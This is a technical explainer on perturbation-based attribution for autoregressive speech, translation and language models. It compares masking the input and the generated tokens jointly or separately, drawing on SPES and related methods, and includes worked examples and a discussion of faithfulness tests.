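# Joint or separate perturbation of the input and the generated tokens when explaining autoregressive models

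## How perturbation explains the next token

An autoregressive model generates its output one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Most current speech recognisers, translation systems and chatbots work this way. The model predicts each token from the input, which is everything it received before it started generating, and the generated prefix, which is the tokens it has already produced. Either can help explain why the model produced a particular token. Perturbation methods mask part of this information, run the model again and measure how much the prediction changes. An analyst can mask parts of both the input and the prefix in the same run or mask one at a time, and the two procedures can give different answers.

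*SPES* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2024) illustrates its method for explaining speech-to-text models with a recording of the question "So what was the next step?" The recogniser receives perhaps two seconds of audio and outputs six words and a question mark.

### The autoregressive factorisation

The recogniser starts from the audio and a special start marker. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary (8,000 tokens for English in this model) and settles on "So". It then predicts "what" from the audio together with "So", predicts "was" from the audio together with "So what", and continues until it emits an end marker. Writing x for the input and y₁ … y_T for the output tokens, the probability of the whole transcription is a product with one factor per step:

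p(y₁ … y_T | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁ … y_T₋₁)

This is the chain rule of probability, which is exact. Explaining a single token means explaining one factor. For the question mark, that factor is the probability of "?" given the audio and the prefix "So what was the next step".

In this arrangement, each generated token is "both an output and an input" (Nguyen, 2026, *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*). The word "what" is the output to explain at the second step and part of the input at every later step. If the recogniser had written "that" instead, all its later predictions would have used the wrong word as input, even with the same audio. Each new token could also help explain later ones, so *Inseq*, a software library for explaining text generators (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023), adds it to the inputs it considers before explaining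 the next token.

The prefix matters more for some tokens than for others. In *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020) traced predictions back through an English–French model with a technique that makes all contributions sum to one. The source sentence's share fell as the translation grew longer, and it dropped sharply at the end-of-sentence token. *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation* (2024) reports the same growth in the prefix's contribution for translation by large language models. The question mark is the clearest case in the recording. Fucci and colleagues found no distinct region of the audio that accounted for it, but the token "what" scored high, which an explanation covering only the audio would have missed.

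### Where the two sides sit

An encoder-decoder model takes in the input and the prefix separately. The encoder converts the input into a sequence of vectors, and the decoder reads the prefix and draws on those vectors through attention, a weighted sum whose weights depend on the token position being decoded. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, describe how each decoder layer of a translation model adds this weighted sum to its own representation of the prefix. They also found that the model can reduce the source's contribution to almost nothing by placing its attention on the end-of-sentence marker or the final full stop, whose vectors it has learned to shrink almost to zero.

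A speech model has the same layout, but its input is a spectrogram, a grid that records the energy of the sound at each moment and frequency. The model of Fucci and colleagues receives 80 frequency channels every 10 milliseconds. If their German translation model receives the same recording, the input stays the same but the prefix changes in both language and word order. The English "So what" becomes "Was also", with "Was" (what) before "also" (so).

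A text-only language model usually has no encoder. The prompt and the generated tokens form one sequence, and the same layers process both. Suppose a user asks such a model to correct the spelling of "so wat was the nexd step". The request is the input, the corrected words are the prefix, and the analyst has to keep track of where the model began to write.

Vision-language models put an image in front of this sequence. In models such as LLaVA, as *DEX-AR* (2026) describes, visual tokens from an image encoder come first, followed by the prompt tokens and then the answer tokens generated so far. If the user supplies a photograph of a slide showing our question and asks the model to read it out, both the photograph and the text request belong to the input.

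### Masking, rerunning and scoring

The simplest perturbation method masks one element, reruns the model and takes the fall in the output's score as that element's importance. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses this leave-one-out procedure as a baseline. It needs only n masked runs for n elements, but it tests each element with all the others in place. If two elements carry the same information, masking either one alone changes the score little, so both look unimportant.

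Random masking tests elements in combination. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) describes a simple version for image classifiers. The method hides a random selection of regions, records the probability of the class being explained, and repeats with new masks. A pixel's score is the average probability over the runs in which it stayed visible, as the survey *Explaining by Removing* (2020) also describes it. Other methods score each element by the average change in the model's output over the runs that masked it. Given enough runs, both approaches give the same ranking if every element is equally likely to be masked and the change is a plain difference in probability.

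As an invented example of the averaging, suppose we want to explain the question mark and consider only three prefix tokens. Masking "what" lowers the probability of "?" by 0.50, masking "step" lowers it by 0.20, masking "So" lowers it by 0.05, and the effects add. Of the eight possible combinations of masked tokens, four include "what". These lower the probability by 0.50, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.75, and "what" scores the average of these drops, 0.625. Calculated the same way, "step" scores 0.475 and "So" scores 0.40.

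The order is right, but "So" has a much higher score than its own effect of 0.05 would justify, because half of the runs that masked it also masked "what". In general, if effects add and each element has masking probability p, the expected score is

(1 − p) × (the element's own effect) + p × (the sum of all effects).

The last term is the same for every element, so it doesn't affect the ranking when the analyst can try every combination. With a random sample of runs, the term no longer cancels exactly, and an element that happened to share many runs with "what" gets too high a score. Sampling is unavoidable in practice because there are too many possible masks to try. For 2,000 spectrogram patches, the number of masks has more than 600 digits.

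Masking also requires a replacement for whatever is removed. Fucci and colleagues set spectrogram patches to zero, which is the recording's average energy after normalisation, and replace the vectors of masked tokens with zeros. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, use the model's padding token when they mask the image or the prompt of a vision-language model. No replacement is entirely neutral. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval patch of image on a plain background, which a classifier may mistake for a balloon.

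### Measuring the change

The most direct measure is the probability drop, which is the token's probability given the original input and prefix minus its probability after masking. If the probability of "next" falls from 0.7 to 0.5, the drop is 0.2. A negative drop means the masked element had been lowering the token's probability.

Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares the two distributions over the whole vocabulary. With P for the original distribution and Q for the distribution after masking,

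KL(P, Q) = Σ P(v) × ln(P(v) / Q(v)),

where the sum runs over every token v. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Imagine a recogniser whose vocabulary at this point holds only "next", "first" and "last", with original probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Masking one patch of the spectrogram changes them to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Then

KL = 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.1) = 0.236 − 0.139 + 0 = 0.097.

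Suppose masking another patch changes the probabilities to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The probability of "next" again drops by 0.2, but the divergence is 0.236, more than twice as large as for the previous patch. Masking this patch has made "last", originally the least likely word, nearly as likely as "next", and the drop in the probability of "next" doesn't capture that change. However, KL divergence has no sign. It measures only how far the prediction moved, so an element that had been lowering the probability of "next" can score as high as one that supported it.

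Speech research uses both measures. Fucci and colleagues prefer KL divergence, partly because a vocabulary of thousands of tokens spreads probability widely, and partly because their models keep several candidate sentences while decoding, so an initially unlikely token can still end up in the transcript. *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (2025) follows them. *The Unheard Alternative* (2025), which builds on the same masking scheme, describes the comparison in terms of the target token's probability.

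### Faithfulness, deletion and insertion

The result is a saliency map, a list of importance scores with one for each element of a side. The map is faithful to the extent that its scores match what the model relied on, whether or not they look sensible to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since no explanation may be able to meet a yes-or-no standard. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two tests that measure this degree. The deletion test removes elements from the highest score down and plots the model's output after each removal. If the scores are good, the probability of the prediction drops sharply early on and the area under the curve is small. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred input and restores elements in the same order, so a large area is good. *Listening with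 Attention* (2026) applies the same idea to speech, where removing or restoring the high-scoring audio frames should affect the likelihood of the token. The two tests may favour different methods. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because its early steps stay close to the real input, whereas insertion starts far from it, with something like a black image.

### Joint and separate perturbation

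Separate perturbation uses two independent sets of masks. The first hides parts of the audio X, producing X′, while the prefix Y, "So what was the next step", stays intact. Comparing the predictions from (X, Y) and (X′, Y) yields scores for the audio. The second set hides tokens of the prefix, producing Y′, while the audio stays intact, and comparing the predictions from (X, Y) and (X, Y′) yields scores for the tokens. In 2021, Ferrando and Costa-jussà used a similar method for translation, with a small amount of random noise in place of masks. They disturbed either the source or the prefix, left the other unchanged, and took the variance of the predicted token's probability as the contribution of the disturbed side.

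Joint perturbation masks elements of both the input and the generated tokens in the same run. It compares the prediction from (X, Y) with the prediction from (X′, Y′) and attributes the change to every masked element. If a run masks the sound of "step" and the token "what", both receive the same score from that run. Such runs can reveal dependence between the two sides, since the token "what" may matter far more when the corresponding sound is missing. But they also raise the problem from the three-token example, because a patch of audio can get credit for the effect of a token. Fucci and colleagues tried both procedures, found that joint perturbation did worse on a deletion test, and adopted separate perturbation.

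The input and the generated prefix also differ greatly in size. Fucci and colleagues divide each second of audio into 400, 500 and 600 patches at three levels of detail, up to a limit that depends on the task. Two seconds of speech would give 800 to 1,200 patches, and longer clips have between 2,000 and 4,500. The prefix has only two elements when the recogniser predicts "what" and seven when it predicts the question mark, counting the start marker and assuming that each word is one token. Images produce a similar imbalance. *Not All Tokens Are Equal* (2026) gives 576 visual tokens per image for LLaVA-1.5-7B, against a few dozen for a typical text instruction, and the generated prefix starts empty. The prefix can become larger than the input when a language model reasons at length about a short prompt.

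Some papers use "joint" to describe methods that perturb only the input. In *XPROMPT*, Chang, Cao and colleagues (2024) call their method joint prompt attribution. Their example is a prompt asking for a story about a doctor and his patient. Deleting only "doctor" or only "patient" changes little, because the model can infer the missing word from the other, so they search for the set of prompt tokens whose removal together most reduces the probability of the original output. Yuan and colleagues report a "joint" setting in which they rank and remove image patches and prompt words together but leave the generated response unchanged.

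## Choosing what to explain and what to hold fixed

Before choosing between joint and separate masks, an analyst has to decide which elements can receive a score. For the recording, these could be the patches of audio, the generated words or both. The model still needs any elements the analyst leaves out, so the analyst usually holds them fixed, which means they keep their actual values in every run and get no score.

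For encoder-decoder models, the Inseq library lets the user include the generated prefix among the scored elements or exclude it. Sarti and colleagues think it best to include the prefix in most cases, because recent tokens help explain behavior such as when the model stops generating. In their example, a model answers "yes" to the question "Does 3 + 3 equal 6?", and the "yes" in the prefix helps explain why it predicts the end marker next. They suggest scoring the source alone for tasks such as word alignment, where the goal is to find the source word that corresponds to each word of a translation.

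A similar choice arises with models that write out their reasoning before they respond. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) distinguish context attribution, which scores parts of a document that came with the question, from thought attribution, which holds the question fixed and scores parts of the model's own reasoning.

### Three settings for one translation

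Nguyen argues that an importance score has no definite meaning until the analyst specifies five things: the quantity to measure, what stays fixed, the output to explain, the process that generates that output, and the elements that may receive a score. Nguyen calls this specification an Attribution Contract. In Nguyen's example, a language model answers the prompt *Translate to French: "The dog is black."* with "Le chien est noir."

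In the local next-token setting, the analyst explains "noir" and scores both the prompt and the prefix. Most of the attribution goes to "Le chien est", which is sensible because those three words narrow down what can come next.

The prompt-conditioned setting explains the same token but holds "Le chien est" fixed, so only the prompt can receive scores. "Black" then gets the highest score. The prefix still contributes to the prediction, but the scores measure only what the prompt adds given the prefix.

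The span-level prompt setting explains the log probability of the whole reply, which is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities. It holds all the generated tokens fixed and scores only the prompt. A prompt word's score can come from its effect on any generated token, such as the effect of "dog" on "chien" or of "black" on "noir".

All three cases use the same model, prompt, reply and attribution method. The scores differ because the analyst is trying to find out something different in each one.

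### The self-attribution fallacy

Analysts can easily compute scores in one setting and interpret them in another. In Nguyen's example, a model summarising a document states a fact that the document doesn't contain. An analyst scores the document and the partial summary together, and the summary's preceding words receive most of the attribution. The analyst concludes that the document had little to do with the error and that the model made up the fact from its own earlier words.

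Nguyen calls this the self-attribution fallacy. The preceding words of a sentence usually help predict the next word, whether or not the sentence is true, so they can score high even when a passage in the document misled the model. To look for such a passage, the analyst should hold the summary fixed up to the error and score only the document. An error caused by the model's own words suggests changing how the model generates text, whereas a misleading passage is a problem with the source.

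An explanation restricted to the input can't attribute any of the output to the prefix, so someone who scored only the audio might make the opposite mistake and conclude that the recogniser produced the question mark without evidence.

### How much the prefix can take

Nguyen measured how much of the attribution goes to the prefix in OLMoE-1B-7B, an open language model. The model wrote answers of up to 16 tokens to 120 questions from Natural Questions Open, a public set of factual questions with short answers.

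The attribution method was Integrated Gradients. It starts from a blank baseline in which every token's vector is zero, moves in small steps to the actual vectors, and adds up how sensitive the output is to each element along the way. For element i, with x as the actual input, x′ as the baseline and f as the output,

A_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

Here f is the logit of the generated token, which is the raw score the model gives it before converting scores into probabilities.

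In the local next-token setting, the generated prefix received 29% of the total absolute attribution. The question received 25%, the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the question) 10%, and template tokens, which separate the parts of a conversation, the remaining 36%. Much of the template tokens' share went to the marker at the beginning, which attracts attention without carrying any content. Without the template tokens, the prefix accounts for about 45% of the attribution. Reading these scores as an explanation in terms of the prompt would therefore misinterpret a large part of them.

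Nguyen then held the prefix fixed and scored only the prompt. This changed the ranking of the prompt tokens, which had a Spearman correlation of 0.63 with the previous ranking, where 1 would mean the two were identical. The overlap between the two top fives was 0.56, so on average about two of the five most important prompt tokens dropped out of the top five.

Ignoring the prefix can change the order of importance within the prompt because the two calculations treat the prefix differently. The first scales the prompt and the prefix up from zero together, so it measures the effect of "dog" while "chien" is only partly present. The second keeps the whole prefix present from the start. This resembles the difference between joint and separate perturbation, which gives some reason to expect that the choice matters. But neither calculation tests masking. Integrated Gradients moves every vector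 smoothly along a single path, whereas random masks remove some elements completely and leave others whole, so the change in order could be larger or smaller with masking.

Nguyen found that the ranking moved about as much when the prefix stayed eligible and only the measured quantity changed. The rankings correlated at 0.62 for the logit and the probability, 0.57 for the logit and the log probability, and 0.47 for the log probability and the probability.

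The figures of 29% and 25% are shares of the Integrated Gradients scores, and we shouldn't treat them as shares of the prediction. The scores should add up to the difference between the output at the baseline and the output at the actual input. In a test of OLMoE on 60 of the questions, they typically missed by 47% of that difference, even with 200 steps. The model sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, and when the selection changes partway along the path from baseline to input, the output jumps in a way that gradients don't capture. Nguyen still found that the resulting rankings beat random ones on 91% of targets in a deletion test.

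The balance between the input and the generated tokens can also shift within one output, which a single percentage for the prefix doesn't show. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) split prompts and written reasoning into units such as sentences, removed units and measured how the log probability of each later unit changed. The average importance of a prompt unit, relative to all earlier units, was high at the beginning of the output, gradually fell, then rose again somewhere between the middle and four fifths of the way through. They suspect that the models were checking their answers against the question, but leave this for future work.

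### Scoring both sides leaves the masking open

Joint and separate perturbation both produce scores for the input and the generated tokens, so either procedure fits the local next-token setting. Separate perturbation uses one set of runs to score each side. Choosing to score both sides therefore leaves open whether to mask them together.

Scoring the prefix as well as the audio can change the audio scores under joint perturbation, but not under separate perturbation. Separate perturbation keeps the prefix intact in every run that produces the audio scores, so they are the same as if the analyst had held the prefix fixed and never scored it. Under joint perturbation, the audio scores come from runs in which some of the prefix tokens are also missing, so including the prefix can change the ranking of the audio patches.

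The method of Wei and colleagues can work either way. Its default version removes one unit at a time, from the prompt or from the earlier reasoning, so no run disturbs both. A second version doubles the number of runs by also removing random pairs, and some pairs contain one unit from each side. In both versions, a regression then estimates the importance of every unit from the same equation:

log p(target unit) ≈ γ + Σ α_s × [input unit s is present] + Σ β_r × [generated unit r is present]

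Each bracket is 1 if its unit is present and 0 if it isn't. The α values are the scores for the input and the β values those for the generated text.

Adding the pairs helped only a little. For one Llama-based model on a set of mathematics problems, the main measure of faithfulness rose from 231.0 to 232.4 (higher is better). This is weak evidence about joint perturbation in general, because the second version has twice as many runs, only some of its pairs cross from one side to the other, and the equation has no term for an effect that appears only when two units are missing together.

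### Influence that arrives through earlier tokens

Holding the prefix fixed can hide the effect an input word has through earlier generated tokens. In the French sentence, the adjective is "noir" rather than "noire" because "chien" is masculine, and the model generated "chien" because the prompt contained "dog". If we mask "dog" and hold the prefix fixed, the model still receives "Le chien est" and will probably still produce the masculine form, so "dog" appears unimportant to the adjective's ending.

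The direct influence of an input element is its effect on a prediction when the earlier generated tokens stay fixed. Its indirect influence is its effect through changes to those tokens. In the recording, the sound of "what" may have little direct influence on the question mark but still influence it indirectly, by causing the model to generate the token "what", which supports the question mark.

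Joint perturbation doesn't recover this indirect influence. Masking both "dog" and "chien" measures how the model's output changes when both words are missing, but it doesn't establish that "dog" led to "chien". For that, we need to explain separately why the model wrote "chien".

Indirect influence becomes a bigger problem as the generated text gets longer. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model find several facts in a long text. The model answered correctly whether or not it reasoned in writing first. They explained the final answer with AttnLRP, a method that traces relevance backwards through the model's layers. The reasoning tokens received about 80% of the attribution, rising to over 90% as the reasoning grew longer.

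Pan and colleagues also knew which input tokens contained the facts, so they could check what share of these ranked in the top 10%. The share was 26% without written reasoning and below 10% with it. They had excluded the generated tokens from this ranking, so the share fell because the scores within the input had become less accurate, not because reasoning tokens had taken the top places.

Conversations with software agents show a similar effect. *Tokengeist* (2026) reports that, with two of the scoring methods it tried, direct attribution found 18% of the relevant source turns on the TauBench benchmark. Tracing each intermediate turn back to its own sources raised this to 87%.

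### Adding up the paths

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) proposes CAGE, a general way to include indirect influence. It starts with any method that can score all the preceding tokens for one prediction. The analyst applies that method to every generated token, sets negative scores to zero, and rescales the scores for each generated token so that they sum to one.

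The result is an attribution graph. Every token is a node, and an edge runs from each earlier token to each later generated token it influenced. Writing A(t, i) for the weight of the edge from token i to token t, the total influence of a prompt token p on t is

R(t, p) = A(t, p) + Σ A(t, g) × R(g, p),

where the sum runs over the generated tokens g that come before t. The first term is the direct influence. The sum adds the influence that arrives through each earlier generated token, including whatever reached that token indirectly. In matrix form this is

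A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix and each power of A covers paths with one more step. The series ends because edges only run forwards and the text has a last token.

As an invented example, take two prompt tokens, a and b, and two generated tokens, c and then d. These are the direct weights:

| Generated token | from a | from b | from c |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
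| d | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

If we hold c fixed and compare only the direct scores for d, b comes out ahead of a by 0.2 to 0.1. But d depends mainly on c, and c came almost entirely from a. Including the path through c gives

- a: 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.73
- b: 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.27

and the order reverses.

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with the usual practice of adding up direct scores, using five underlying attribution methods and models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. CAGE improved explanation quality by up to 40% on average and by 134% in the best case. They chose datasets that require several steps of reasoning or retrieval, since a one-token answer has no intermediate tokens to trace. The gains are good evidence that indirect influence matters for multi-step outputs, but we shouldn't expect the same improvement on a short transcription.

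CAGE also depends on strong assumptions, including that influence is linear, so that a path's contribution is the product of its weights. Actual generation is less smooth, because the model either writes a token or doesn't. Suppose masking a lowers the probability of c from 0.95 to 0.60. CAGE would pass this large effect on to d. Yet a model that always picks the most likely token would still have written c, so d would have followed the same prefix as before.

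The weights also can't be negative. Walker and Ewetz exclude negative scores because multiplying them along a path would flip signs and make scores cancel out. The explanation therefore doesn't show when a prompt word made the output less likely. And since the weights into each token sum to one, the prompt tokens' shares of the influence always add up to 100%, even if the model answered mostly from what it had learned in training.

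Yuan and colleagues add up paths in a similar way for vision-language models. Their method, VTRACE, includes a factor γ that controls how much longer paths count:

γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + … = (I − γW)⁻¹ − I

Here W contains the direct scores, each divided by the largest. In one example, the relevant part of the image is an officer's cap. Direct attribution ranked it 164th out of 176 image patches. Following the single strongest path through the generated text raised it to 51st, and counting every path raised it to 2nd, because its influence had passed through several tokens, including "wearing" and "badge".

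The example shows many weak paths adding up, but it is only one image. The full VTRACE method did better than seven other methods across six benchmarks, but it also rescales the image scores against the text scores, so we can't tell from that comparison how much of the improvement came from counting paths.

### Cheaper and signed alternatives

Explaining every generated token separately is slow when there are thousands of them. FlashTrace, the method that Pan and colleagues developed in response to their results on long reasoning, treats groups of tokens together. A first pass explains the final answer. A second pass takes the reasoning tokens that received scores, weights them by those scores, and explains them as a single group. The final scores for the input are

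first-pass scores + ρ × second-pass scores,

where ρ is the share of the first pass that went to the reasoning. In the example with a, b, c and d, ρ is 0.7 and the answer is again 0.73 to 0.27, because c is the only token in between. With more intermediate tokens, the second pass will leave some of the influence on earlier reasoning. Further passes could trace this too, but Pan and colleagues use only one extra pass in their experiments.

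Pan and colleagues compared this shortcut with tracing every token on a set of multi-step questions. FlashTrace scored 0.128 on the deletion test, where lower is better, against 0.116 for the full calculation, and took 0.72 seconds instead of 11.2. That seems a reasonable trade for long outputs. But the scores it assigns to tokens measure how much information passes from one token to another, which Pan and colleagues distinguish from a causal effect. They rely on perturbation tests to show that the two agree.

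*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains the full response, including the reasoning, instead of tracing influence token by token, so it belongs to the span-level setting. It runs the model once with the original prompt and once with the chosen prompt tokens masked, keeps the response identical in both runs, and divides the resulting change in the response's log probability among the masked tokens. The scores add up to the measured change and can be negative. The sign matters in the paper's example, where the context names two possible answers, William Shakespeare and the composer William Walton, and a word may support the response or count against it. CAGE would set the negative scores to zero.

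Because the reasoning is part of what DeltaTrace explains, a prompt word gets credit for the reasoning it supported. But every token in the response counts, whether or not the answer depended on it, so a prompt word that led the model into a long digression could score higher than one that determined the answer.

DeltaTrace had a better (lower) deletion score than FlashTrace on 10 of 13 tasks with the same Qwen model, including 0.070 against 0.128 on the multi-step questions. But the test measured the probability of the full response, which is the quantity DeltaTrace divides up, so the result is weaker evidence about which method better identifies the prompt words behind the final answer.

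### Regenerating the prefix

All of these methods keep the generated text fixed. The alternative is to change the input and let the model generate again. If we replace "dog" with "chair" in the translation prompt, the model will probably write "La chaise est noire". The adjective changes from "noir" to "noire" because the noun before it changed. If we make the same replacement but hold "Le chien est" fixed, "noir" should remain the likely continuation. The difference between the two results is the input's influence through the prefix, and calculating it doesn't require assuming that this influence is linear.

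Regeneration shows what the model would have written if the input had been different. A fixed prefix shows which parts of the input support a particular token, given what the model had already written. Nguyen writes that regenerating "answers a different contract". Wei and colleagues make the same distinction, between cause and effect within one piece of reasoning and effects on the range of reasoning a model might produce. They study the first, partly because the second requires sampling many new outputs, which takes far more computation than scoring an existing one.

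Changes in the output's length also cause practical difficulties. Suppose masking the sound of "what" makes the recogniser write "So the next step." The original question mark was the seventh token, but the new sentence has only five, so we can no longer compare the probability of the same token in the same place. We could ask whether the sentence still ends in a question mark, but then we would be explaining something different.

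Many models also generate text partly at random, so two runs can differ even when the input is identical. An analyst then has to regenerate several times with and without the mask to see whether the mask had an effect. Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, sampled 500 responses to each of 300 ambiguous questions and compared their meanings and the internal model features that contributed to them. Some responses with similar meanings depended on different features. An explanation of one response may therefore not hold for another, even if both give the same answer.

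A fixed prefix is usually better for an existing transcript or translation, since the analyst wants to explain those particular words. Regeneration is more useful when the analyst is considering a change to the input. Holding the faulty summary fixed can identify a passage in the document that supported the false statement. Deleting that passage and generating a new summary would show whether the error goes away.

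## Perturbing the input and the generated tokens separately

SPES leaves the recogniser's transcript unchanged and computes two saliency maps for each token, one over the spectrogram and one over the preceding tokens. It computes each map from a separate set of runs.

### The audio runs

SPES first divides the spectrogram into patches using SLIC, a clustering algorithm from image processing that groups neighbouring points of similar colour. In a spectrogram, energy takes the place of colour, so a patch tends to follow the outline of a sound instead of cutting across it as a square would. SPES repeats this at three scales (400, 500 and 600 patches per second), so two neighbouring points can share a patch at one scale and belong to different patches at another.

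The number of patches k at each scale is

k = min(length of the recording, τ) × patches per second,

where the limit τ is 7.5 seconds for transcription and 5 seconds for translation. Beyond this length the patches get larger instead of more numerous. Fucci and colleagues added the limit because a given number of runs explores a smaller fraction of the possible masks as the patches multiply. When they let the number grow freely, the explanations became less faithful as recordings got longer. Above 30 seconds, using the same number of patches for every recording did better by about 7.5 points on their deletion test.

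SPES then runs the model 20,000 times. In every run, it masks each patch with probability p_spec = 0.5, which sets about half of the spectrogram to zero. The recogniser was trained with SpecAugment, a common technique that also sets parts of the spectrogram to zero, so it has had some exposure to such gaps.

The prefix stays intact in all these runs. Writing Ψ for the model's probability distribution over the next token, X for the audio and Y for the prefix, the result of one run is

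r_audio = KL(Ψ(X, Y), Ψ(X′, Y)),

where X′ is the masked audio.

### The token runs

The token map comes from another 2,000 runs, in which the audio stays intact. In each run, SPES zeroes the vector of each prefix token, including the start marker, with probability p_tok = 0.4, a value that Fucci and colleagues chose by validation. The result of one run is

r_tokens = KL(Ψ(X, Y), Ψ(X, Y′)),

where Y′ is the masked prefix.

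The prefix needs fewer runs because it has fewer elements. The question mark's prefix has seven tokens, so only 128 masks are possible. Even the rarest, which hides all seven, has a probability of 0.4⁷, or about 0.0016, so it should come up about three times in 2,000 runs.

### Averaging the runs

Both maps use the same formula to turn the results into scores. For element j,

S_j = Σ r_i × (1 − M_ij) / Σ (1 − M_ij),

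where the sums run over all the runs i on that side, and M_ij is 0 if run i masked element j and 1 if it didn't. The score is therefore the average divergence over the runs in which the element was missing.

Here is an invented example with three tokens and only four runs:

| Masked tokens | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.9 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.2 |

- Token 1: (0.1 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.55
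- Token 2: (0.9 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.95
- Token 3: 0.2 / 1 = 0.2

Token 1 scores almost three times as high as token 3, even though masking token 1 alone changes the prediction half as much as masking token 3 alone. One of the two runs that masked token 1 also masked token 2, so token 1's score includes some of token 2's effect.

As in the earlier example with "So", "what" and "step", running every combination corrects the ranking. If the effects still add up, the three missing runs give 0.3, 1.1 and 1.2. The scores then become 0.65, 1.05 and 0.70, which puts token 3 ahead of token 1 again. Actual KL divergences may not add up this way, and then no number of runs will completely separate the tokens' effects.

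Because the runs use only a sample of the possible masks, the audio scores always contain some of this error. Each patch is missing from about 10,000 of the 20,000 runs, and any other patch is missing from roughly half of those, typically within half a percentage point. If a weak patch happens to be missing together with a strong one in a few extra runs, its score gains about 0.5% of the strong patch's effect. That is small for one pair, but each patch can pick up error from hundreds of others, so the order of the weakest patches isn't very reliable. Separate perturbation does guarantee that a patch can pick up credit only from other patches, and a token only from other tokens.

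Fucci and colleagues also tested which parts of the procedure matter. Their deletion test for speech recognition tracks the rise in the word error rate, so a higher score is better. The full method scored 92.5. Using a single scale lowered the score only to 92.2, and replacing the clusters with a regular grid lowered it to 90.7. Replacing KL divergence with the drop in the token's probability lowered it the most, to 87.4.

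### Reading the audio map

In transcription, the important part of the audio should move forward as the words do. Fucci and colleagues compared the maps with word boundaries marked by a program that finds where each word begins and ends in a recording. Scores were higher on average inside a word's boundaries than outside. In our recording, the patches that mattered for "was", "next" and "step" resembled those for "war", "nächste" and "Schritt" in the German translation, so both models appear to rely on the same sounds.

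The maps also distinguish frequencies. The words "so" and "no" differ only in their opening consonant. The map for "so" had high scores above 4,000 Hz, where an *s* has most of its energy, and the map for "no" had a peak near 300 Hz, where the murmur of an *n* has most of its energy.

Some audio maps had no such concentration. To find out which tokens these maps belonged to, Fucci and colleagues calculated each map's kurtosis, which is high when a few scores are far above the rest, and averaged it for each token that occurred more than 100 times. The averages were generally high for full words and lowest for punctuation marks, the end-of-sentence marker and the word "years".

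Punctuation makes no sound of its own, and the end marker follows a full stop or a question mark whatever the audio contains. The speaker does pronounce "years", but Fucci and colleagues attribute its scattered map to the number that often comes before it. Once the model has written "twenty", it may need little of the audio to predict "years".

A scattered map is only indirect evidence that the model relied on the number. It means no small group of patches stood out, which could also happen if the audio contained the same information in several places. Kurtosis also describes the shape of a map, not the size of the effect, so doubling every score leaves it unchanged. To show that the model relied on the number, we need a high score for it in the token map, and Fucci and colleagues give no figures for that.

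### Reading the token map

Two positions in the prefix usually score high. The token immediately before the one being explained has the highest average, and the start marker has the second highest. It makes sense that the nearest word matters, but the start marker is identical in every sentence, so it carries no information about a particular sentence. Fucci and colleagues compare it to the "attention sinks" of language models, initial tokens that act as anchors because of their position. The marker's high score suggests that the model works badly without it, so we shouldn't treat the score as evidence about the sentence's content.

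The more interesting cases are those in which some other token scores highest. Fucci and colleagues list the tokens for which this happened in at least a quarter of their occurrences, including these:

| Token explained | Output language | How often a token between the start marker and the latest token scored highest | Most frequent such token |
|---|---|---|---|
| ) | English | 40.5% | ( |
| ? | English | 29.1% | What |
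| ) | German | 87.6% | ( |
| zu | German | 29.3% | um |
| an | German | 25.1% | sich |

German uses "um … zu" where English has a single "to". The paper's example translates "to get people out of their chairs" as "um Menschen aus ihren Stühlen zu holen", with four words between "um" and "zu". Once the model has written "um", German grammar calls for a "zu" later in the clause, so "um" is a reasonable explanation for "zu". The same holds for "What" and the question mark in English, and for opening and closing brackets.

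These cases are less common than the examples might suggest. For "zu", "um" had the highest score 23 times and an earlier "zu" had it 11 times, but the start marker or the latest token scored highest in about 70% of the occurrences of "zu". The examples are plausible because they match what a linguist would expect, but the deletion test removes only audio, so it can't confirm that the token scores are faithful.

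### Later studies kept only the audio map

Four studies from 2025, all co-authored by Fucci, build on SPES. They each use the audio map, but none presents a map of the generated tokens.

The choice between joint and separate perturbation matters least for *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, which tests whether attention weights could replace the much slower perturbation method. These weights cover only the encoder's output, so they can't be compared with a token map. The study averages the attention weights over the decoder's layers and correlates them with the SPES audio map, finding values between 0.49 and 0.63 across models, languages and tasks. It then correlates them with a second map, made by masking the encoder's output vectors, again with the prefix intact, and finds values between 0.52 and 0.75. The paper treats these correlations as the share of relevance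 that attention captures, which is generous, because a correlation of 0.6 means that one set of scores accounts for 36% of the variance in the other.

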